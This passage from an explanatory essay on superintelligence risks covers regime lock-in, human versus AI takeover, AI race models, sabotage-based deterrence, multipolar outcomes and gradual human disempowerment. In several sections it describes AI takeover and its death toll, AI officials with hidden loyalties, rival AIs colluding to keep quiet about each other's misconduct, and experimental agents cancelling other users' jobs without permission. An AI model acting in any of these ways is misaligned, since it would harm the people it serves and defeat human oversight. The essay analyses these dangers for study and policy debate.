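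Other states might also attack to prevent a singleton from forming, so trying to end war this way could cause a war. A world with one set of decision-makers also has fewer chances to discover that they are wrong. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* points out that if power is concentrated, the people who shape the future will probably hold fewer value systems. Moral diversity has drawbacks, but it allows moral trade, in which groups with different values each give way on what matters less to them.

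In another possibility on Borretti's map, the singleton follows an impersonal set of values instead of an operator's wishes. There would be no human ruler, but whose values the singleton would follow remains an open question. The case for a single power is therefore strongest when its task is narrow and other institutions can still dissolve it. But those institutions would need power of their own, so the single power would not strictly be a singleton.

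### How a regime could become permanent

*What is lock in* reports a definition by the physicist Jess Riedel, under which an AGI singleton's values are locked in if they never change. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that an institution run by AGI could pursue almost any set of goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

The regime would first have to preserve its goals. A written constitution does this badly, because later generations disagree about what it means. An AI system could store a much more detailed record of what the founders wanted, possibly including working digital copies of their minds, and consult it whenever a new question came up.

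It would then have to protect the record from damage. A computer can keep several copies, compare them at intervals and replace any that disagree with the majority. Suppose each bit, the smallest unit of data, has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in any one copy at the yearly check. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two are, and the chance of that is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or three in a trillion. With nine copies, at least five must be wrong:

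P ≈ 126 × (10⁻⁶)⁵ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻²⁸

Here 126 is the number of ways to choose five copies out of nine. For a record of a trillion bits over a billion years, the chance of any permanent error would be about one in eight million. The calculation assumes errors are independent, so it covers random damage but not an attacker who changes all nine copies at once.

Preserved goals have no effect unless someone acts on them. In a human dynasty, each new ruler may abandon the founder's policy. If each successor has a 90 per cent chance of keeping it, the policy has about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten successions. AI officials would not grow old, so there would be no succession crisis. The regime could test each new system against the original goals and replace any that had drifted from them with an earlier copy.

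Finally, the regime would have to survive attacks and disasters. It could keep copies of itself far apart, so that no single earthquake or fire could destroy them all. If it had no outside rival, nobody could defeat it in war, and its AI police could stop a rebellion before it became dangerous.

Finnveden and colleagues list the events that ended or changed past regimes, and an ASI would weaken each of them without making it impossible.

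| Past source of change | How an ASI could prevent it | When it could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | No other state has a comparable system | A rival catches up before the regime can disarm it |
| Ageing and death | AI officials keep pursuing the stored goals | The founders die or quarrel before agreeing on what to store |
| New technology or social change | The regime screens inventions and ideas | A discovery undermines the beliefs behind its goals |
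| Internal rebellion | AI soldiers and police do not join in | Some of the systems are misaligned or secretly loyal to someone else |

The last row is probably the most important. Lock-in requires nearly perfect alignment, because the AI officials must keep the same goals through every upgrade and every new situation. If developers still could not verify an AI system's goals, the regime's founders could not either.

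A regime founded on a religion or an economic theory might discover evidence that the doctrine was false. It could then change its goals, reinterpret them or stop doing research, though stopping might leave it vulnerable to threats it hadn't foreseen. Rulers could also deliberately leave room for change, for instance by letting later generations revise most of the rules.

In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky called lock-in a weak point in his case that this could be humanity's most important century, and described his discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* later supplied much of the missing detail, but it argues that stable institutions are feasible, not that anyone will build them. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime would have to keep its average risk of collapse below about one in 1.4 million a year. Error correction can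 make random failures that rare, but nobody knows whether design mistakes can be made equally rare.

A regime could do great harm in far less time than that. One that survived for 300 years would outlast everyone who remembered living in a free society.

### Could a cruel regime be worse than extinction?

Extinction would end all suffering along with everything good, so a regime could be worse than extinction only if it contained enough lives that were worse than no life at all. People usually prefer survival under a tyranny to extinction, partly because tyrannies end and the survivors' descendants may be free. That reason would not apply to a regime that could never be removed.

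An ASI could also remove some practical limits on cruelty. Victims of past regimes eventually died, guards sometimes took pity on them, and prisons used labour and money. A regime with advanced medicine and automated guards would face none of these limits. If digital minds were conscious, the regime could copy them, and its victims might far outnumber any human population.

Most political cruelty has served a purpose. Rulers terrorise people to discourage rebellion, and force them to work because they need what the workers produce. With a superintelligence, rebellion would be hopeless and machines would produce more than slaves, so a selfish ruler might have little reason to hurt anyone. Cruelty would then come mainly from sadism, revenge or an ideological belief that some people must be punished. These motives are less common than greed, though people who seize absolute power may be more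 likely than others to have them.

The comparison also depends on an ethical question that forecasting can't settle. Suppose a permanent regime kept 99 per cent of ten billion people comfortable and tortured the remaining 100 million. Someone who adds up all the good and bad in people's lives might prefer this to extinction, but someone who thinks one person's comfort cannot make up for another's torture would not. Making the regime last longer doesn't resolve the disagreement, because it increases both the comfort and the torture.

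### Human takeover and AI takeover

Davidson argued in a 2025 essay, *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, that a person who took over the world with AI could be worse than an AI that took over for itself. One of his reasons is that evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in people, whereas developers try to reward honesty and kindness in AI systems and can monitor what they do. Current models are often more patient and less selfish than the average person.

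The comparison should be between an AI and a human who would each seize power, not between an average AI and an average human. Davidson accepts that this counts heavily against the AI, because its training must have gone badly wrong if it took over, and it might have alien goals that led to a future with nothing valuable in it. He thinks it also counts heavily against the human, since people willing to take over the world are likely to be unusually ruthless, manipulative or self-centred.

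People are probably more likely to survive a human takeover than an AI takeover. Almost any dictator would want some people to exist, if only family, friends and admirers, while an AI might be indifferent to everyone. Greenblatt roughly estimates that an AI takeover would kill about half of all people on average. There is no obvious equivalent estimate for a human takeover, although a war for world control could also kill billions. An AI might be less likely to be vengeful or sadistic, so a human takeover may carry a higher risk of deliberate cruelty, though a lower risk of extinction. Davidson concludes only that a human takeover might be worse, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

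The forum post *New 80k problem profile* reports two objections to distinguishing human takeovers from AI takeovers. The first is that most takeovers would probably involve both people and AI systems seeking power, so it might be unclear at the time who was in charge. For example, a coup staged by a general with an AI that had plans of its own would fit neither category well. The second is that most of the future's value might be lost either way.

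Preventing a coup by the people who control an AI system differs from preventing a takeover by the system itself, because some measures reduce one danger and increase the other. For example, restricting the most capable system to a dozen trusted people makes it harder for the system to escape or for criminals to steal it, but their exclusive access makes a coup easier. Auditing a model for hidden goals could reduce both dangers, because it could reveal a secret loyalty to an executive as well as a goal that nobody intended.

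## What happens if many rival actors have it?

In a multipolar world, no single ruler can dominate everyone else. But the rivals might fight each other with weapons their ASIs designed, or make peace on terms that exclude the rest of humanity. The main dangers depend on whether the rivals are a few states, many companies or almost everyone.

| Who holds ASI | What keeps the balance | What upsets it |
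|---|---|---|
| A few states | Each can retaliate against the others or sabotage their systems | One pulls ahead, or its rivals wrongly believe it has |
| Many companies | Customers can switch, and governments can enforce the law | Competition rewards cutting safety, or one company outgrows its government |
| Almost everyone | Defenders have the same tools as attackers and greatly outnumber them | Someone discovers a weapon that is cheap to make and hard to stop |

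These cases can overlap. Two states might have the most capable systems while companies sell slightly weaker ones to the public.

### The race to build it first

Rivals that all want superintelligence have a reason to cut safety precautions in order to finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

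A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ determines how much capability matters compared with taking risks. If µ is low, even a weak team can win by skipping precautions.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s·e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

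s · e / µ = 1/n, so s = µ / (e · n)

If this exceeds 1, every team chooses complete safety. Safety falls as enmity rises, because losing becomes more painful. It also falls as the number of teams grows, because a team has little reason to worry about the safety of an AI it will probably never finish.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When µ is 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

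| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only their own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities is dangerous here because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risk, so extra teams can help by making a weak team less likely to win. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

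In this model each team chooses once, so rivals cannot react to each other or agree to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that keep adjusting their speed and find, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to stick to a slower pace. Secrecy may therefore make a race safer while rivals ignore each other, but more dangerous once they try to cooperate, because neither can check what the other is doing.

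It is also unclear whether fear of a disaster would slow a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that rivals race no matter how large the catastrophe would be, because they would lose too much by waiting and coming second. Fudenberg and Koh find that a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing. Both could be right, since the first result is about how bad a disaster would be and the second is about how risky it is to race.

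### A few states: deterrence by sabotage

A state that expects to lose the race could try to stop a rival from winning. In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that this threat could keep the peace. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

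Under MAIM, each state watches its rivals' AI projects and threatens to disable any that could give one state control over the others. A state might begin by secretly spoiling a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks, the bombing of data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down. The threat is to sabotage a rival before it has a decisive weapon, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence.

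Deterrence only works if states can see what their rivals are doing. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold points out that chips and data centres are easy to count but may be poor guides to progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that owed much to better algorithms. A state could also overestimate a rival's progress and attack it for buying chips meant for an ordinary cloud service. Closer spying might not reduce tensions, because a spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its methods too.

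States would also have to decide when to act. Hendrycks suggested a threshold at which thousands of AI systems do AI research without people. David Abecassis objects in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this leaves very little time, and that a state could approach the threshold in steps too small to justify an attack. If AI does 60 per cent of a laboratory's research one year and 70 per cent the next, for example, it is hard to say when an attack would be justified.

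Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would stop a project. Developers can restart a spoiled training run from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have affected. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China sabotaged each other and both projects continued more slowly. A state that wanted to do more than delay its rival would have to threaten wider attacks, which could lead to war.

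In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself. Frightened states would consider sabotage even without a written doctrine, so agreed steps and inspections could only help. They add that thresholds can be vague, since American generals have threatened a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without specifying how destructive. They also expect fully automated research to take months or years to produce ASI, which would leave time to act.

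The first reply is convincing about secret attacks, which states already prepare against each other, but less so about missiles. A doctrine that makes bombing a data centre seem normal could also make leaders more willing to do it. The case for MAIM is strongest if states use the delay to set up inspections, because sabotage alone would have to succeed repeatedly.

If several states did get ASI, they would need a different kind of deterrence, in which each was sure it could strike back after a surprise attack. An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of disabling each of 20 independent data centres has only a 12 per cent chance of disabling all of them, so spreading out the computers makes a first strike less attractive. Before anyone has ASI, however, spreading them out also makes sabotage harder. States would want data centres exposed at first and protected later, and they would have to agree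 on when to switch.

ASI could also upset the nuclear balance, for example by designing defences that stop nearly all missiles. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making AI infrastructure more resilient to deter conflict. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly prefers restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war. A state that expected to survive coming second would have less reason to attack the leader, unless it thought the winner could dominate everyone permanently.

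### Many companies

War between rival companies is unlikely because they do not have armies and a government can fine them, break them up or shut them down, but competition still pushes them to hurry. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn of firms racing towards AGI, in which dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed. When governments break up large companies, it is usually to protect customers, but breaking up AI companies could make AI less safe. Allowing them to merge would reduce the pressure to hurry but concentrate power.

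Being honest about risks can also have bad effects. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) considers a laboratory that publishes evidence of a dangerous capability. Advanced projects produce such evidence more often, so a competitor learns that the laboratory has probably made progress. If the competitor thinks it can still catch up, it may bring forward its next training run. But the warning also makes racing look more dangerous, which is a reason not to speed up, and a competitor that is too far behind may give up. The laboratory could instead warn a regulator in confidence, but outsiders would then have to trust both.

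The balance between companies therefore depends on a government strong enough to enforce the same rules on all of them. It would break down if one company became more powerful than its government, or if the two joined forces, as in some of the coups described earlier.

### When almost everyone has access

Falling costs would spread today's AI abilities widely even if AI stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues imagine that anyone could repeat, for a few dollars, work that only leading laboratories can do now. One example is an AI project that found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux that let users gain extra privileges, and drafted fixes for them. The same search could help a company fix its computers or help a criminal break into them.

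Genewein and colleagues note that contests such as cyber defence are an exception to this cheap access because they may still require the best models. If attackers and defenders both use more AI, a hospital with last year's system could become less secure, even though that system would once have been the best in the world.

Bostrom describes the worst case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. So far most have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed), but one might be black and destroy the civilisation that draws it. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large factories, but if people could have made them at home from ordinary materials, many cities would probably no longer exist.

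One hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless society changes in important ways. States currently cannot reliably stop every dangerous individual or cooperate to solve every global problem, and people's motives vary enormously. If one person in ten million wanted to cause mass death, there would be about 800 such people worldwide. If each had a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, about eight would succeed.

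Bostrom considers global government and much more effective policing as ways to prevent this. Watching everyone closely enough to stop 800 people would also give the watchers enormous power, so protection against a black ball could make permanent tyranny easier.

Supporters of defensive, decentralised development hope to avoid that choice. The Foresight Institute calls this approach d/acc, for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration. Societies would develop protective technologies faster than dangerous ones and spread control over them, rather than restrict everything. Air filters in public buildings, for example, would reduce the spread of both natural and engineered viruses without anyone having to monitor the public.

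How well defenders can hold off attackers depends on the field. Defenders have to close nearly every opening, because an attacker needs only one. Suppose a program has 1,000 serious flaws and an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of finding each. If the defender fixes 99 per cent of them first, ten remain, and the attacker still has a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one remains, the chance is 10 per cent. Software could eventually favour defenders, because developers can prove that a program lacks certain kinds of flaw and can copy repairs everywhere. A new disease is harder to stop, because giving people immunity takes longer than updating software.

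### Giving defenders a head start

Defenders benefit most if they learn about a weakness before attackers do. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. The newer post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

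Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems to those standards in several years, but will now do so in the first half of 2027. Three days before they announced the weaknesses, they and six other companies supported the US government's call for everyone to switch faster, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Organisations therefore have some time to prepare before the attacks become widely known.

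Nobody knows how much time that is. If two companies found the weaknesses separately, a third could probably do the same, and it would know from the announcement that there is something to find. Spies may also have stored encrypted messages that they cannot read yet. Switching to new standards protects future messages but not copies already made.

Publishing is sometimes better than secrecy. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use, so other researchers could learn from the attacks without putting anyone at risk. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thinks AI has become good at this work at the best possible time, because the internet is already replacing its older cryptography.

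Developers can apply the same idea to whole models. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI decided in September to limit the strongest cyber abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first. Restricting access this way helps if defenders can fix vulnerabilities before others build an equally capable model. It does little to protect against a weapon with no defence, and it requires everyone else to trust the few who get access first.

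### Would rival ASIs make peace?

Rivals usually have a reason to bargain, because war destroys some of what they are fighting over. Suppose two ASIs dispute 100 units of resources, and a war, which either is equally likely to win, would destroy 20. Each expects 40 units from fighting, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than 40.

The political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why bargaining can still fail. Each side may misjudge the other's strength and have a reason to bluff. If each ASI believed it had a 70 per cent chance of winning, each would expect 56 units from war, and no split of 100 could satisfy both. A side that is falling behind may also attack early because it expects the stronger side to break any promise later.

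ASIs might solve these problems better than states do. They could run the same simulations of a war and agree on the likely result. Two of them could even merge by building a successor that combined their goals in proportion to their strength. If the successor controlled both sides' resources, neither could break the agreement after becoming stronger. But each would have to be certain that the other had not hidden a preference in the successor. People cannot yet check this, but ASIs might be able to.

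Peace between ASIs could be bad for people. If people relied on one ASI to report another's misconduct, the two could agree to keep quiet. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were far weaker than ASI, yet they cooperated without anyone having planned it. Systems from different developers might be less likely to collude, especially if people rewarded them for reporting each other and limited their contact. Limiting contact would become harder once the ASIs traded and negotiated for their owners all day.

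Would people get a share of the gains? If they controlled the ASIs, it would depend on who owned the systems and how governments taxed them. If they did not, they would depend on how much the ASIs cared about them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models several AIs that each decide how much of their output to give to people. AI number i receives

(1 − αᵢ) · κ · (rᵢ − xᵢ) + αᵢ · u(X)

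Here rᵢ is AI i's share of total output, xᵢ is what it gives away and X is what people receive from all the AIs. The weight αᵢ measures how much it cares about people, and κ how much it values what it keeps. People's welfare u rises with X, but each extra unit helps them less than the last.

In equilibrium, if one AI gives anything, every AI that cares more gives everything it has, so the less caring AIs can leave most of the giving to others. This could also weaken the generous ones over time. Suppose a caring AI and a selfish one start with equal resources, but the caring one's resources grow by only 5 per cent a year because it gives some away, while the selfish one's grow by 10 per cent. After 50 years, the caring AI's share of the total falls from half to about 9 per cent.

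People would not necessarily become poorer. If the caring AI always gave away the same proportion of its resources, people would receive about 11 times as much as at the start. They would lose out if the selfish AI used its larger share to outbid them for land and energy or take these by force.

### What happens when everyone has their own agent

An experiment with current models gives some idea of how separate agents handle conflicting requests. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator serving every user with teams in which each user had their own agent. The experiment covered up to five models and 77 scenarios in which users competed for something they shared but could reach a sensible compromise. The table gives results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings, with agents that could message each other.

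| What users shared | Measure of success | Separate agents | One coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget for research | Value of finished work, compared with the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| Machines for testing software before a deadline | Value of released work, compared with the best possible plan | 81% | 92% |
| A full clinic calendar, with patients' details spread over several calls | Urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 70% | 85% |

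In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. The user's agent nearly always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but that agent often completed the order before reading the request.

Larger teams often did less. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted on the computing budget fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. Agents based on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models cancelled or reduced other users' jobs without permission several times per run, while those based on Opus 5 never did.

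Communication did not always help. Without messages, team performance collapsed in the computing and assistant settings, but in the clinic, where agents could still read shared patient notes, teams did as well or better for every model except one.

The remedies were simple but differed between settings. Adding a coordinator agent to set priorities helped with the computing budget but hardly at all with group orders. When Paliskara and colleagues blocked each group order until the agent placing it had read its messages, 73 per cent of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the same model's success rate from about 70 to 95 per cent, higher than with the coordinator.

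ASIs would probably not forget to read their messages, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often they would fail. The experiment is better evidence that an agent can serve its own user reasonably well while the group does badly. Most of the remedies also relied on someone who could set rules for every agent, as a clinic can, but nobody has that authority over rival states. The coordinator did better partly because it heard every request and had no stake in the result, but a world ruler might not be so impartial.

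### Failure without a villain

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a larger failure of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In his main story, companies automate their management because AI makes decisions faster and more cheaply. They trade more with one another, and their activities become too complex for people to regulate. Profits rise, so no owner wants to stop. The companies eventually use up resources that people need to survive, such as drinking water and oxygen, although nobody wanted that result.

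Critch argues that such a process can continue no matter which participant people remove. If one company refuses to automate, a competitor takes its customers, and if a government closes one factory, another country builds a replacement. Making each ASI obey its company would not help, because obedient ASIs would keep their companies competing.

One objection to Critch's story is that obedient ASIs could warn their owners of the coming disaster and draft an agreement to stop. The story therefore requires that the owners ignore the warning, fail to agree or have already lost the ability to give orders. They could plausibly fail to agree, because each would do best if only the others stopped, and one who cheated might gain a permanent lead.

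The threat of death would give owners a stronger reason to cooperate than most shared problems, because winning would not protect any of them. They would have much less reason to stop if the harm fell mainly on people outside the agreement or grew a little every year.

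## Could people lose their influence without anyone seizing it?

In Critch's story, companies use up what people need to live. People could also lose control of their institutions while the world stays peaceful and grows richer, through many small decisions that each make sense. For example, a company might replace its accountants because AI is cheaper, and a ministry might let AI draft its regulations because the drafts contain fewer errors. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that enough such decisions could permanently deprive humanity of influence, even if no person or AI system ever tried to take power.

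### Why institutions need people

People influence institutions partly through deliberate choices, such as voting for a party or buying from a different shop. They also have influence because institutions cannot function without them. A king at war needs soldiers and taxpayers, a factory owner needs healthy workers, and even a dictator has to keep enough people fed, trained and willing to cooperate. If AI took over the fighting, work and administration, institutions would lose this reason to look after people, who would have only their votes and consumer choices to protect them.

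Cultures also depend on people. A community whose beliefs stopped its members from farming would starve, and the beliefs would die out with it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, accepts this part of the argument but rejects much of the rest. Once machines grow the food, a community could teach that human life is worthless and still be rich enough to spread the idea.

A loss in one area makes losses in the others more likely. People who lose income have less to spend on campaigns and lawyers, so they have less say over tax law. If AI systems also write most of the news, voters may come to see the new arrangement as normal.

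Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment could lead to absolute disempowerment, because people without influence could do little to stop an institution from putting their land to another use.

### From wages to political voice

Suppose a country taxes wages at 30 per cent and income from capital, such as profits and rents, at 15 per cent. AI then triples the country's income but halves total wages.

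| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 270 |
| Tax on wages | 18 | 9 |
| Tax on capital | 6 | 40.5 |
| Share of tax revenue that comes from wages | 75% | 18% |

The government now collects about twice as much as before. With the extra revenue it could replace 85 per cent of the lost wages without raising either tax rate.

But the government has less reason to look after its people. Schools and hospitals used to partly pay for themselves, because educated and healthy workers paid more tax. A general strike used to stop the machines too, which cut off most of the government's revenue. If the machines can run without people, a strike threatens at most 18 per cent of that revenue, while the owners of the data centres can threaten to move abroad and take much of the rest.

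Suppose the owners then ask for a lower tax on capital, and the government agrees so that they stay. Benefits fall, and the people who depend on them have less money to campaign for the old rate. They still have enough votes to elect a different government, so the process could stop here. It continues only if votes count for less once voters have lost their economic importance.

### What a worker would be worth

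The example assumes that wages fall. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, asks what would happen to wages if AI could do all valuable work given enough computing power (compute), and compute kept growing.

He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as literature or hospitality. The economy cannot keep growing unless bottleneck work expands too. If some of that work were left to people alone, their limited number would hold back everything else, so machines eventually take part in all of it. Some supplementary work may still be done only by people, but it must pay less than the cost of the compute that would replace them, or employers would automate it.

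A worker is then worth the compute that he or she saves. If all work is bottleneck work and all workers are alike, the economy's output Y and the wage w are

Y = A · (Q + c · H)  and  w = A · c

Here Q is the amount of compute, H is the number of workers, c is the compute it takes to replace one worker, and A is the output of one unit of compute. The workers' output is added to the output of compute, so more compute no longer makes a worker more productive.

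Suppose there are a million workers, replacing each one takes 10 units of compute, and each unit produces $5,000 a year. The wage is then $50,000 a year, however large the economy becomes.

| Compute | Annual output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million units | $100 billion | $50,000 | 50% |
| 100 million units | $550 billion | $50,000 | 9% |
| 1 billion units | $5.05 trillion | $50,000 | 1% |

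If a new program halves the compute needed to replace an accountant, accountants' pay falls by almost half. But if programs for every job improve by the same amount, wages don't change, because each unit of compute then produces twice as much.

Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and that the world's computers together perform 10²¹. On these figures, the computers match 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Their capacity would have to double 16 to 23 times to match eight billion people, or fewer times if programs work more efficiently than a brain.

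Restrepo also argues that in a competitive economy, workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI, because they could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. Some individuals could still earn less. The argument also fails if the zone needs land or energy that AI companies want, although he thinks AGI would help to expand the supply of both.

The transition to this end state could be disruptive. If compute is scarce, automation is gradual and workers have time to move to other tasks. If compute is plentiful and the only constraint is developing the programs, a new program can take over a task as soon as it works. People whose tasks are still hard to automate could earn very high pay until the last of those tasks is automated, and then see their pay fall suddenly.

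### Can scarce human tasks keep wages high?

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank tasks by how much compute a machine needs to perform them. As technology improves, machines can do more demanding tasks. This pushes workers into the tasks that remain, which lowers wages. But investment in machines also makes the remaining tasks more valuable, which raises wages. Whether wages rise or fall therefore depends on whether automation or investment happens faster.

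Wages can collapse while some tasks still require people, because too many workers end up competing for them. Korinek and Suh start with machines doing 61 per cent of tasks. By their formula, with no further investment, wages collapse when that share reaches 82 per cent. Investment delays the collapse and in some cases prevents it.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
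| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They keep rising, while output grows by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before that point |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | They collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

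In both AGI scenarios, the starting values imply that wages end up about 64 per cent lower than they started. Output in the baseline case grows by 18 per cent a year.

This result is compatible with Restrepo's argument that workers as a group cannot lose, because the two models compare wages with different starting points. Restrepo starts from an economy with no compute. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after the collapse is exactly what people would produce without any machines, so his guarantee holds there too. But workers in that model start out earning nearly three times as much because they already work with machines. The guarantee does not protect the part of people's present pay that depends on equipment someone else owns.

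Wages could keep rising if there were always enough tasks that machines could not do. An ASI would outperform people at virtually all tasks, so the exceptions would probably be physical work or jobs that society reserves for people. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that labour can keep a positive share of income if essential physical tasks take too much compute to automate. Some tasks that are easy for people, such as walking over rough ground, are hard for machines. That may protect plumbers for longer than accountants, but an ASI could also design better robots.

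Korinek and Suh call jobs reserved for humans "nostalgic" and give priests and judges as examples. With enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even after machines could do everything. A law that only a human may be a judge would also preserve some human influence, unless judges began to sign whatever the AI drafted.

Scarce natural resources make the outlook for wages worse. If land or minerals account for a tenth of the economy, investment eventually stalls, and wages peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario. Slower automation could raise wages in an AGI scenario, but society would give up a growing share of its output.

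### Falling wages and falling living standards

People could lose their wages and still become richer. In the earlier example with 100 million units of compute, workers earn $50 billion and the owners of compute earn $500 billion. If the million workers owned the compute equally, each would have $550,000 a year. If 10,000 of them owned all of it, each owner would receive $50 million from it, while everyone else would still have $50,000. A 10 per cent tax on income from compute would give every worker another $50,000, enough to replace their wages if the jobs disappeared.

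Living standards can also fall while wages stay the same. If data centres and wealthy owners competed for land and pushed a worker's rent from $15,000 to $40,000 a year, a worker earning $50,000 would have $10,000 left for everything else instead of $35,000.

Restrepo suggests either paying a universal income or treating compute as a public resource and sharing its returns. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) discusses similar proposals, including universal basic capital, which gives every citizen a stake in companies, and a public fund that invests in companies and distributes the returns. It also warns that companies can avoid corporate income tax by moving profits and patents abroad. A tax on activity, such as the amount of text AI models process, might be harder to avoid.

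Owning shares is probably safer than receiving a benefit, because a government can cut a benefit in its next budget but has to confiscate or dilute shares to take them away. However, people who can sell their shares may do so when they need money, which would concentrate ownership again. A public fund avoids this but leaves people dependent on whoever runs it.

Wages also protect workers in a way that neither arrangement fully replaces, because an employer who stops paying loses the work, whereas a government that stops paying a benefit saves money. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told 80,000 Hours that people living on a basic income might have to become something like full-time activists, because lobbying would be their only way to get more. He also expects that keeping "legacy" humans could come to seem irresponsible if the same resources could support millions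 of virtual beings.

### Would votes be enough?

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI agents, replies that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Most voters would have an interest in taxing the owners of AI, who would have the money to pay.

States funded by oil, which political scientists call rentier states, give some idea of how governments behave when they need little from their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as a warning and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have long used oil money to pay for public services and jobs. But citizens there cannot vote their rulers out, so the two countries are better examples of relative than of absolute disempowerment.

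Norway also earns a great deal from oil but has remained a democracy. It already had a strong parliament and trade unions when it found large reserves in 1969, and it later put much of the income into a public fund. Its example suggests that countries should settle who owns AI, and what citizens can claim from it, while governments still need workers.

The comparison with oil states is too pessimistic in one way, because many of them were never democracies, whereas some countries that lead in AI have well-established elections and courts. It is also too optimistic, because oil rulers still need engineers, soldiers and police, and they share wealth partly out of fear of revolt. An obedient ASI could do the work of all three groups and make revolt hopeless.

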